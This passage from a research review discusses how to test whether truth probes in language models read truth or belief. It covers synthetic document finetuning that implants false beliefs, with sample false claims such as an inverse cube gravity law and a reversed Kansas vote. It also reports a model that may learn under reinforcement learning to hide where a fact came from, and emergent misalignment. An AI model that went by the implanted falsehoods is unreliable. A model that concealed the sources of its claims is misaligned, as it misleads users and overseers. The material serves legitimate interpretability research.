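| Truthful answers to facts the model knows | Truth, belief or the answer |
| False answers to facts the model knows | Truth, belief or the reverse of the answer |
| Both of these | Truth or belief |
| Both, plus statements on which the model is mistaken | Truth |

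Telling or training a model to answer falsely can produce test cases only as far as the third row. The perfect scores in the ally and rival game are equally good evidence for a truth probe and a belief probe. Distinguishing the two requires statements on which the model's own belief is false.

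## Building test cases from false beliefs put into a model

Researchers can train a false belief into a model instead of searching for statements it already gets wrong. The truth label then stays fixed while the model changes, which makes the test unusually clean. "Cakes should bake at 450°F" is false before and after the training, so if a probe's score for it rises, a change in the model must be the cause. It is hard to show that the model now believes the claim, because it may only have learned to repeat it or to play a character who believes it.

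### How synthetic document finetuning works

The most successful method so far is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which finetunes a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as fact. Slocum and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.3 70B in five steps:

1. Describe, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and likely consequences.
2. Have another model propose types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type, then write the documents.
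3. Have that model criticize and revise the documents.
4. Put the same short marker at the start of every document, leave the marker out of the training loss, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Finetune the model to predict the text.

Each claim took 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate. Step 4 stops the model from bringing up the claim where it isn't relevant. Without it, the model often mentioned the claim in answers to distantly related questions, and its activations carried traces of the subject even on unrelated web pages. A probe might respond to those traces rather than to a belief.

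The variety of the documents also matters. When Slocum and colleagues replaced them with 40,000 paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions but relied on the claim less in related tasks, a difference that direct questions alone would not have revealed.

### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted their false claims by how strongly they contradict what the model already knows:

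| Grade | Example | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf | Reports of what happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
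| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The main experiments used 24 claims, nine of them egregious and five in each of the other grades. The grades are rough, since the cake claim counts as egregious alongside a claim that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question was a better guide, and accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of belief.

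Claims about events after the model's cutoff are the easiest to implant but make awkward test cases. The researchers picked surprising real events and wrote false versions in which the events never happened, so the unmodified model often already leaned towards the false version. The truth labels also need checking, because at least one seems wrong. The paper lists the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers as a false claim, but they took place.

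### Which claims survive a challenge

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two methods that take less compute. One was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote to be as convincing as possible. The other was mechanistic editing, which directly edits a model's weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F.

Prompts and SDF both led the model to use the false claims in practical tasks and rough estimates, though less reliably for egregious claims. Mechanistic editing mostly failed. Prompts and SDF gave different results when the model was challenged. One false claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, which they actually rejected. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, after a warning that it had been finetuned on something false, while the prompted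 model answered that voters had defeated it.

Models trained with SDF also maintained most of the implanted claims through a four-turn debate, while prompted models often abandoned theirs. More reasoning made little difference. In one test, Qwen3-32B switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Egregious claims were the least robust, especially when the researchers asked the model to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim.

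Two further experiments help show what makes a model hold the false belief. In the first, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened belief only in the egregious claims. In the second, the researchers finetuned the model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true. The model no longer showed the belief once they removed that prompt. So a model finetuned to assert something false may learn to play a role rather than believe the claim.

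Smith and colleagues argue similarly that the beliefs and motives of finetuned models in general are about as hard to work out as those of ordinary models. SDF supplies good candidates for false beliefs, but each one still has to pass the behavioural tests.

### What an ordinary truth probe does

The truth probe that Slocum and colleagues trained on general knowledge scored most implanted claims as true and the original facts as false, except for the most egregious claims. Here is what that means for the Kansas claim, with invented scores:

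| Statement | Truth label | Belief label after SDF | Score before SDF | Score after SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas voters approved the amendment | False | True | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Kansas voters rejected the amendment | True | False | 0.90 | 0.20 |

After SDF, the probe's outputs for both statements match the belief labels, and its accuracy by the truth labels falls from 100% to 0%. Although it was trained on truth labels, the probe seems to have learned to read something about the model's own stance. A tester with only truth labels might conclude instead that finetuning had broken the probe. That explanation is less likely because the researchers checked that such probes still worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

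The probe may be detecting something other than belief. Training on forty thousand documents makes the implanted claim more likely as text, so the probe could be tracking that likelihood. The results also depend on the format. Those above come from multiple-choice questions, but when Slocum and colleagues used ordinary chat answers, the probe made many of the same errors on the unmodified model. A tester therefore needs to score the probe on the model before training, in the same format.

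The prompted model is a harder case. The probe also scored its claims as true, although the model abandoned them when challenged. The probe may have detected only what the prompt asserted, or the model may have accepted the claims until it had a reason to doubt them. Slocum and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They repeated the probe test with the warning about false finetuning in the prompt, and the probe's scores fell more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. The model's answers had shown the same pattern. Since the scores and answers moved together, at least roughly, the belief label should come from the same context as the activations.

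Slocum and colleagues counted only complete reversals, in which the probe got both answers wrong. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses a graded measure instead:

margin = (mean score of true versions − mean score of false versions) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

Suppose the true version averages 2.4 before finetuning and 1.2 after, while the false version averages 0.4 before and 2.0 after. If the standard deviation is 0.8 both times, the margin in standard deviations falls from +2.5 to −1.0, so the false version now ranks higher. If the margin fell only to +0.5, the change would still be large, but a count of reversals would miss it.

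The paper calls the margin after finetuning the "surviving belief in the true fact". In versions of Qwen 3.6-27B finetuned on false facts, a larger surviving margin correlated with more misaligned answers to two sets of questions (r = 0.96 and 0.77 across facts). This suggests the margin measures something that affects behaviour. But more obviously false claims might produce both a larger margin and more misalignment, whatever the model believes. The margin also comes from a probe, so using it as a belief label to test probes would be circular.

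### Adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues built a stricter test using adversarial probes, which are trained on implanted claims labeled by whether they are actually true. If such a probe can still mark implanted falsehoods as false, the activations must contain something that distinguishes those falsehoods from truths.

They used the same procedure to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single model, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also included 20 facts they hadn't implanted. Each probe trained on 59 of the 60 topics and then classified statements about the remaining one. A probe that had only memorized which claims were false would fail on the new topic, and one that treated every implanted claim as false would fail on the implanted truths.

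The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they failed on all claims about events after the cutoff and on three of the five claims about events before it. So even when a model acts on a false claim and an ordinary probe scores it as true, a probe trained on different data can often correctly classify it as false.

Slocum and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the model secretly disbelieves those claims, because the documents may have left some other trace. To look for one, they used a sparse autoencoder to break an adversarial probe's direction into more interpretable features. Some of these features responded to false statements, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to words suggesting that something is normal.

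The last kind probably comes from the documents, which described their claims as surprising or unexpected much more often than ordinary web pages do. The implanted truths rule out a probe that relies only on signs of synthetic text, but not one that relies on signs more common in documents about false claims. When the researchers left the implanted truths out of the training, the probes caught more of the claims from before the cutoff, which suggests that SDF leaves such traces.

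A failed adversarial probe is also hard to interpret. The model never learned what happened after its cutoff, so its activations may contain no truth about those events for a probe to recover. Failure on those events therefore doesn't show that SDF replaced a true belief with a false one. The false claims about events before the cutoff are more informative because the model could have learned the truth, but there were only five. A stronger probe, or one applied to another layer, might also have succeeded where this one failed.

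### Role-play and emergent misalignment

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, tests whether a model that plays a historical character takes on the character's beliefs. For each of 15 characters, the researchers generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false claims that the character would have accepted. One of the statements for Charles Darwin is that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The researchers compared these with "era-false" statements, which are also false and on similar topics, but the character would have rejected them.

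Both groups have the truth label "false," so a probe that follows truth should not separate them. If the model took on Darwin's beliefs, a probe that follows belief should score the aether statement higher.

The researchers tried several ways of getting a model to take on a character. One was to finetune it on 300 answers written in the character's voice. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, first trains a model to match a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on narrowly harmful data (here, bad medical advice) makes a model behave badly in many other areas.

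They put the probe scores on a calibrated scale, where 0 is a model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. The behavioural tests resemble those of Slocum and colleagues, except that the researchers first put the claim into the model's own earlier answer. They then challenged it or asked a question that depended on it. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Calibrated shift | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
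|---|---|---|---|
| Character finetuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After character finetuning, the model answered 98% of questions about its identity in character. Yet the probe's output barely changed, and the model usually gave up the false claim when challenged. It defended statements that were both true and accepted in the character's time 65% of the time, so finetuning had not made it give up every claim under challenge. On this evidence, the aether statement should not be labeled "believed" just because the model asserts it as Darwin.

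After Open Character Training, the model defended era-believed claims 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. The paper gives a probe shift of +0.12, but elsewhere uses the same number for the difference between the shifts of era-believed and era-false statements, so the number doesn't belong in the table.

The two rows of the table aren't fully comparable either. The +0.05 shift is for era-believed statements, while the +0.28 shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The 56% and 82% figures cover all 13 kinds of statement the researchers tested, including harmless facts. On ordinary factual controls, the probe shift was only +0.01, but the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates. The paper describes this as general rigidity rather than a sign of misaligned beliefs.

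Emergent misalignment is therefore a poor source of belief labels unless the tester measures each kind of statement separately. Denials of historical events are the most promising, because they have clear truth labels and the largest probe shifts. Statements such as "Joseph Stalin was a great leader" are partly value judgements, which don't belong in a test of truth against belief.

### Why the protection gap looks so large

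Sturgeon and colleagues report another measure, the protection gap, with much larger values:

protection gap = change for era-believed statements − change for era-false statements

For Llama 3.3 70B at layer 56, the shift was +0.93 after character finetuning, +0.86 with a character prompt and +0.56 after Open Character Training. These figures use raw probe scores, so they aren't comparable to the calibrated shift of +0.05.

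A gap can be positive even when no score rises. At layer 30, a character prompt lowered the probe's truth scores for era-believed statements by 0.91 and for era-false ones by 1.88, which gives a gap of +0.97. Scores for statements that really are true also fell, and era-believed statements fell least.

With a probe refitted to each finetuned model, the protection gap at layer 56 on the calibrated scale was within 0.04 of zero after character finetuning and +0.20 after Open Character Training. The gap shows that a character has some selective effect on the probe, but not that the model has come to represent the character's beliefs as true.

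Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether probe scores predict behaviour for individual statements. Among era-believed claims, the model defended about 7% of those scoring one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. However, the scores came from layer 30, where they found that the probe couldn't tell ordinary true statements from false ones once the statements were in chat format, though it worked well at layer 56. The link with behaviour may therefore depend on something other than truth, such as plausibility.

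### Do prompts change the probe or not?

There is an apparent conflict here. Slocum and colleagues found that a prompt could make a probe score a false claim as true, even though the model abandoned the claim under challenge. Sturgeon and colleagues found that character prompts hardly change how the model represents truth. For Qwen 3 8B, a character prompt produced a calibrated protection gap of only +0.03. But the two experiments differ in nearly every detail:

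| | Slocum and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Argues that one false claim is true | Describes a character's identity, era and way of speaking |
| Statements | The claim that the prompt argues for, and the correct alternative | Many claims that the character would probably accept |
| Format | Multiple-choice question with an answer | Short statement in the user's message |
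| Probe's training data | Multiple-choice questions in chat format | Plain statements without chat formatting |
| Measure | How often the probe gets both answers wrong | Average change in score |

The difference in measures alone could create some of the gap. If a false answer rises from 0.45 to 0.55 while the correct one falls from 0.55 to 0.45, Slocum and colleagues count a complete reversal, although the average change is only 0.10.

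Format is a somewhat less likely explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they rescored their data with the answer in the model's turn of the conversation, as Slocum and colleagues did. But Sturgeon and colleagues didn't convert their statements into multiple-choice questions, so they tested only part of the difference in format.

The biggest difference is probably what the prompt asserts. A prompt that argues for a claim gives the model direct evidence about it, so a probe that is sensitive to the prompt will react too. Schouten and colleagues saw this with their probes on science questions. Telling the model that it is Darwin only suggests what Darwin would say about the aether, without giving any evidence about the aether itself.

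No one has yet tested this explanation directly. A tester could give the model the aether statement with either the Darwin prompt or a prompt arguing that the aether exists, then score the statement in both formats with the same frozen probe. If the aether prompt moved the score much more in both formats, the content of the prompt would be the likely cause. The two studies conflict little on behaviour, since both found that a model can assert a false claim fluently and then drop it when challenged.

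### A model trained to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new finetuning run for every claim or set of claims, so building a large disagreement set takes a lot of compute. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tried to train one model that believes any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. They generated documents for thousands of false facts, as in SDF, but put the matching fact in a tag before each document. They also included some true facts so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood.

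They then tested the model on facts it hadn't trained on. Their "belief rate" is the share of responses that act on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 without the training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000.

Part of that rise may come from the model no longer citing its source. In a smaller experiment, the unmodified model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of responses, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The problem is clearer in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it acted on the tagged fact about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that this model was mostly following the tag.

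They also examined the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, which translates a middle-layer activation into the words it would make the model more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the unmodified model, the average count at the end of the tag was 0.53 for false facts and 0.01 for true ones. In the trained model, it was about 0.01 for both.

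The lens readings therefore showed no sign that the trained model registered the tagged facts as false, but this isn't enough to establish that it believed them. Training also reduced the count for false statements placed in the system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the words may have become rarer partly for other reasons. The trained model also kept its claim through two rebuttals in only 47% of conversations, and the lens reading didn't predict which claims it would keep (its correlation with persistence was +0.03).

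Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate further, to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. They warn that the model may simply have learned to hide where the fact came from. In one failed run, it reached a perfect belief rate while writing almost no reasoning. A high score on a measure of belief is weak evidence that the model believes the fact if training rewarded that measure.

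Training with tags did less damage than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to recognize invented things, such as a mineral called "orrenite". Ordinary SDF models gave an average probability of 0.34 that these things were real, compared with 0.12 for the model trained with tags and 0.01 for the unmodified model. Implanting one false belief can therefore change the model's view of other statements, so after SDF a tester should measure the belief labels again for the whole test set, including the control statements.

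### Confirming the belief before scoring the probe

A tester can put these lessons together as follows:

1. Choose false claims that the unmodified model rejects but doesn't find absurd. Claims about events before the cutoff and subtle technical claims are the best candidates. Write the matching truth for each one and check both labels.
2. Choose a similar number of true facts that the model doesn't already accept. Implant them with the same procedure, and make sure that the two sets of documents use words such as "surprising" about equally often.
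3. Run the full belief-labelling procedure on the finetuned model, for the true facts as well as the false claims.
4. Keep a false claim in the main set only if the model now accepts it and rejects the matching truth. Report the others separately, along with how many there were.
5. Only then score the probe. Run a frozen probe on the model before and after finetuning, and also a probe refitted on unrelated facts, in case finetuning has turned the truth direction.

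If the model accepts the false Kansas result in nearly every wording, relies on it in 17 of 20 tasks and keeps it in 18 of 20 challenges, that claim belongs in the main set. The false law of gravity does not belong there, even if the probe scores it highly, because the model rejected it when asked to criticize a text.

Testers can use the implanted truths to check whether a probe is reacting to the training itself. It also helps to add a third group, made up of falsehoods that similar documents discuss and correct. The model would have seen these in training but should still reject them. Testers must confirm that it does, since Slocum and colleagues' warning notices did so little to stop models from believing plausible claims.

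| Statement | Follows truth | Follows belief | Scores anything from the documents as true | Scores anything from the documents as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted falsehood that the model accepts | Low | High | High | Low |
| Implanted truth that the model accepts | High | High | High | Low |
| Corrected falsehood that the model rejects | Low | Low | High | Low |

A tester who used only implanted falsehoods couldn't tell the second kind of probe from the third, or the first from the fourth. Using all three groups together, the tester can tell all four kinds apart.

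The sample size is the number of independent claims, which is likely to be small when each claim needs thousands of documents. Even if a probe matches the model's belief on all 20 claims in a test, the 95% Wilson interval has a lower bound of 84%.

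## Judging a claim that a probe generalizes

When a probe scores poorly against truth labels in a new setting, the cause could be the probe or the model, and belief labels can help tell which.

### Negated statements

The best-known failure involves the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which is a small neural network instead of a linear formula. They trained it on LLaMA-30B's activations for affirmative statements on subjects such as animals and cities, then tested it on science facts, a subject it hadn't seen. They also tested it on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true, and repeated the experiment with statements about companies. The ranges below cover three late layers:

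| Test statements | Accuracy, no negations in training | Accuracy, with negations from the other subject in training |
|---|---|---|
| Science facts | 81% to 83% | |
| Negated science facts | 37% to 41% | 53% to 60% |
| Companies | 72% to 77% | |
| Negated companies | 43% to 56% | 57% to 63% |

The probes in the last column had also seen the affirmative version of every negated test statement. A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negation only when it was wrong about the original, and would score roughly 18% on the negated facts. The actual scores of about 40% lie between that and guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data. Their linear CCS probes also performed poorly, with an accuracy of only 53% to 56% despite a very low loss on pairs of statements and negations.

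Bao and colleagues replied in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that the inconsistency may lie in the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on negations of the same statements. The probes generalized on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

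The trend suggests that the model matters, but the test was easy to pass because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. Truth scores also can't show what improved. Larger models may understand "not" better, or they may represent affirmative and negated truths along more similar directions. *Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper that also addresses the failure on negations, starts from an idea close to the second possibility. It reports 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements with a new classifier. According to Bao and colleagues, the classifier's design reflects a finding that the truth direction for affirmative statements differs from the general truth direction. If so, a probe trained only on affirmative statements could misread a negation that the model understands.

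To decide between these accounts, a tester needs to know how the probed model itself answers each statement and its negation:

| Model's answers | Frozen probe's scores | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the statement, rejects the negation | High for both | The probe or its training data |
| Accepts both | High for both | The model, which has no settled belief |
| Accepts both | High for the statement, low for the negation | The model's answers, which don't use information that the probe can read |

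In the second and third rows, the two answers average to a support of about 0.5, so the belief label is "none" and neither item counts against the probe. If most items fall in the first row, the next step is to train a probe on affirmative and negated statements from other subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann's last column is a partial attempt at this, but it included only about 550 negations, which may be too few for a neural network. In *Language models are not naysayers*, Truong, Baldwin and colleagues tested how models including GPT-3 and InstructGPT handle negation. A similar test on the same models and statements as the probes would help here.

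### Statements that the model writes itself

Probes trained on statements that researchers wrote often have to judge answers that the model generates. Bao and colleagues tested this with trivia questions, sampling 20 answers to each from Llama-3.1-8B. About 55% of the answers were correct. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones.

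This is a modest success by the truth labels, but the belief labels could make it look better or worse. The model may believe some of the wrong answers, and a belief probe should accept those. But random sampling also produces answers that the model would reject if asked, and the probe should reject those.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, designed a test for the second kind of answer. They asked models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers such as Hillary Clinton. They asked separately where Clinton was born and what her profession is. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies contradicted it, and a correct answer only if the model got all such questions right. Finally, they put the answer back in the model's reply and let the model continue, to see whether it would retract the answer.

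The three smaller models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On these questions, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them, Qwen2.5-7B 11% and Olmo2-7B 13%. On questions about the children of celebrities' parents, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 15%, Qwen2.5-7B 3% and Olmo2-7B 1.5%. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers to the first kind of question. Another model judged what counted as a retraction, and agreed with people on 77 of 80 examples.

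Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 correct and incorrect answers from three other question sets. GPT-4-turbo wrote the incorrect answers, and each probe read the activation at the end of an answer. On the models' own answers, the probes predicted correctness poorly, but from the middle layers onwards they predicted retraction much better, giving low scores to answers that the model later took back. Three measures of the model's uncertainty predicted retraction little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533.

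They interpret the probe's score as the model's "momentary belief". When a model fails to retract an answer, on this view, it believes the answer while writing it, even though it knows better when asked separately. To test whether the probed property affects retraction, they moved the activation at the end of the answer towards "correct" or "incorrect", using a direction from the same unrelated training data. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the questions about birthplace and profession:

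| Change to activations | Stops right after the answer | Wrong answers retracted | Wrong answers retracted if "is" follows the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 26% | 57% |
| Towards "correct" | 99% | 1% | 32% |
| Towards "incorrect" | 0.2% | 93% | 97% |

The direction affects whether the model stands by its answer. Pushing the model towards "incorrect" made it retract correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones. After Yang and Jia finetuned the model to say whether its answers were correct, the original frozen probes also predicted correctness better. The facts hadn't changed, so the probes must have picked up a change in the model.

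### Is it belief that the probe reads?

If a belief is a stance that holds up across questions, tasks and challenges, the model doesn't believe that Clinton was born in New York, because it says otherwise when asked. The belief label for the answer is therefore "false", the same as the truth label. Yang and Jia's selection rule makes the two labels agree on every item, so a probe that predicts correctness poorly also predicts belief poorly. The probe instead predicts whether the model will stand by what it has just written.

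That could still be a short-lived belief, but retraction is a weak measure of it. Adding the word "is" after the answer more than doubled retractions, from 26% to 57%. The added word comes after the activation the probe reads and can't change it, so the same probe score preceded very different retraction rates. In many cases, the model failed to retract only because it had stopped writing. Adding "is" made almost no difference on the celebrity questions. Retraction also depended on how the question was worded. Llama retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the question began "Can you name", but only 6% when it ended "Just name one."

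The activations also contain more information about correctness than the first probes detected. A separate probe trained on Llama's own correct and incorrect answers was 82% accurate on similar answers. Some of that accuracy may come from the data, because Yang and Jia added reference answers to the correct group when the model produced too few correct answers of its own. But if the 82% reflects real information about correctness, the activations contained that information while the model wrote answers it didn't retract.

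"Commitment" is a safer name than "belief" for what these probes read. *Not One Belief* (2026) also supports this, describing a probe fitted to a model's first answer and then frozen while the user replies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading followed whichever answer the model kept.

A better test would leave "Hillary Clinton" in the conversation and ask the model, in several wordings, where she was born. It could also include a related task, such as choosing the city for a plaque at her birthplace. If the model says New York and puts the plaque there, its belief has changed for the moment, and Yang and Jia are right. If it says Chicago but still doesn't withdraw "Hillary Clinton", the probe is measuring commitment to the answer.

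### A probe that favours the correct option

In Yang and Jia's experiment, the probe's output usually matched the model's wrong answer. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a case where a probe's output differed from the model's wrong answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It answered logic puzzles by choosing "True", "False" or "Unknown" after some written reasoning. Kirin trained a probe to predict the model's choice from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

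On the 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 69.7% of the time (95% interval 62% to 78%) and the option the model went on to choose only 17.4% of the time (11% to 25%). It therefore did well on the truth labels and badly on the answer labels, although Kirin trained it on answer labels. About 88% of the model's readable answers were correct, so the two labels mostly agreed in training, which makes this result less surprising.

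The correct option depends only on the puzzle, which is in the prompt, so the probe may pick up features of the puzzle that go with each option before the model has worked anything out. One of Kirin's checks supports this explanation. When the model gave two answers to the same puzzle with different options, the probe matched each answer's own option only 54% of the time, which is no better than chance. The probe's reading seems to depend much more on the puzzle than on how a particular attempt is going, so it does not establish that the model knew the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

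These items have no belief labels, and supplying them would be hard because the model may not have a belief about the answer after 48 tokens. A tester could stop the reasoning at that point and ask for the answer in several formats. If the model usually gave the correct option, the probe would have detected a belief that later changed. If its answers were spread across the options, the probe would be either detecting information that the model could not express in its answers or computing part of the puzzle's solution itself.

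Kirin's probe reads the activations before the model has stated an answer, and Yang and Jia's reads them just after, so the two results don't contradict each other. Committing to an answer may change what a probe can detect, but the models, tasks and training labels also differ. Applying one frozen probe to the same items before and after the answer would test whether commitment has this effect.

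Kirin also shows how question difficulty can look like generalization. A second probe used the same 48 tokens to predict whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. But on a further 1,164 puzzles, combining that confidence with simple facts about the puzzle gave 0.681, about the same as the 0.683 from the activations. Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same puzzle removes the effect of difficulty. The probe still ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, but a language model trained to read the visible text did so in 72%.

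### Controlling for the form of the answer

Wrong answers may also differ from right ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can learn those differences. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, designed labels to prevent this. They took answers that a model had generated and added the word "True" or "False" to each. The probe's task was to say whether the added word was right:

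| Model's answer | Added word | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "True" | 1 |
| Correct | "False" | 0 |
| Wrong | "True" | 0 |
| Wrong | "False" | 1 |

With equal numbers in each row, the answer alone can't reveal the label, and neither can the added word. Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks on trivia questions and tested them unchanged on two other sets of questions, HaluEval and PopQA. The table compares their AUROCs with those of probes trained in the usual way, on answers labelled correct or wrong:

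| Model | HaluEval, controlled | HaluEval, usual | PopQA, controlled | PopQA, usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The controlled labels did better in five of the six comparisons. On the original trivia set, the usual labels did better for Gemma and Llama, as we would expect if they let probes exploit quirks of one dataset. But the two kinds of probe read different tokens, so some of the gain could come from token position. Position clearly matters, because the controlled probes still worked on Gemma when moved to the end of an answer with no added word, but were near chance on Llama and no better than chance on Qwen.

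Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal, since their neural networks usually beat linear probes. This is hard to judge because their labels depend on whether the added word, "True" or "False", matches the answer's correctness. A linear probe can't work out that match from the word and the correctness separately, for the same reason that it can't reverse an answer only for rivals. It succeeds only if the model has already represented the match. A neural network can work out the match itself, so it could beat a linear probe even if the model represented correctness in a perfectly linear way.

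These labels control for the form of the answer but still record truth. If a model believes a wrong answer, a perfect belief probe will accept "True" after it and be scored as wrong. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and models often request clarification instead of answering. The scoring counts those requests as wrong, so some of the low PopQA scores may reflect missing knowledge or an odd labelling rule. The experiment already sampled 32 responses to each question, so a tester could start on belief labels by counting how often the model gives each answer, then question the model further about the common ones.

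### Explaining a low score in a new setting

The simplest explanation for a low truth score is that the model doesn't know the facts. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on up to a million statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", with false versions that changed only the answer. In the Qwen2.5 models, probe error (1 − AUROC) fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. Larger models may represent truth more clearly, but they surely also know more of these facts. If a model made random mistakes on 18% of the statements, a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would also have an error of 0.18. To test this explanation, the tester should score the statements without a belief label separately. If it is right, the truth AUROC should be about 0.5 on those statements and much higher on facts that the model knows.

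A probe's AUROC against truth labels could fall below 0.5 because the probe follows either the model's mistaken beliefs or its false answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites two such AUROCs from other groups, 0.376 and 0.374, and cautions against assuming that they have the same cause as its own. Testing the probe on facts that the model knows but answers falsely can distinguish the two explanations, and testing it on myths that the model rejects can show whether it follows popular belief instead.

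A probe may also transfer poorly because the truth direction has moved, or because the probe learned too narrow a version of it. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on TruthfulQA that was 82% accurate there but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets. Training on more than 40 varied datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a probe trained only on cases where a prompt had asked for dishonesty had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The paper's more broadly trained probe still did well, so poor transfer doesn't rule out a direction that works everywhere.

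To test whether the direction has moved in a new setting, the tester can refit the probe there on facts the model clearly knows, then compare it with the frozen probe on other known facts. The refitted probe needs a control trained on shuffled labels, because such controls don't always score at chance. Kirin's shuffled-label probes picked the best of several answers 33% to 42% of the time, when chance was 28%. Sometimes only the threshold has moved. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, switching from plain text to chat format shifted the scores but not the direction. Such a shift would lower accuracy but leave AUROC unchanged.

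| Explanation | Where the frozen probe goes wrong | Check that separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | Statements with no belief label | Scores stay high on known facts, and refitting on known facts doesn't help with the rest |
| The model believes otherwise | Statements on which the model is mistaken | The probe matches the belief there, and still does on known facts that the model answers falsely |
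| The probe follows the answer | Known facts that the model answers falsely | The probe matches the answer instead of the belief |
| The probe follows popular belief | Myths that the model rejects | The probe scores them above obscure falsehoods that the model also rejects |
| The direction has moved | Known facts that the model answers honestly | A probe refitted on other known facts in the new setting works |

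More than one explanation can be right, since a harder subject may involve both more ignorance and more false beliefs. If even the refitted probe fails on known facts, the chosen layer may not contain the information, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

### What to report

A claim that a probe generalizes should come with the following:

1. **The change being tested.** Say what is new (subject, wording, context or model) and confirm that the probe's weights, layer, token and threshold stayed the same.
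2. **The truth labels and their likely errors.** In one of Kirin's maths tests, the original procedure marked 747 of 2,400 answers wrong although they were right, mostly because the model had run out of space.
3. **The belief procedure.** Give the context, the questions and the thresholds. It can be as short as the five-sample check in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, provided that the tester keeps the items that the model gets wrong.
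4. **The size of each group.** Count agreements, accepted falsehoods, rejected truths and statements with no belief.
5. **Scores under both labels for each group**, with intervals that treat related items as one.
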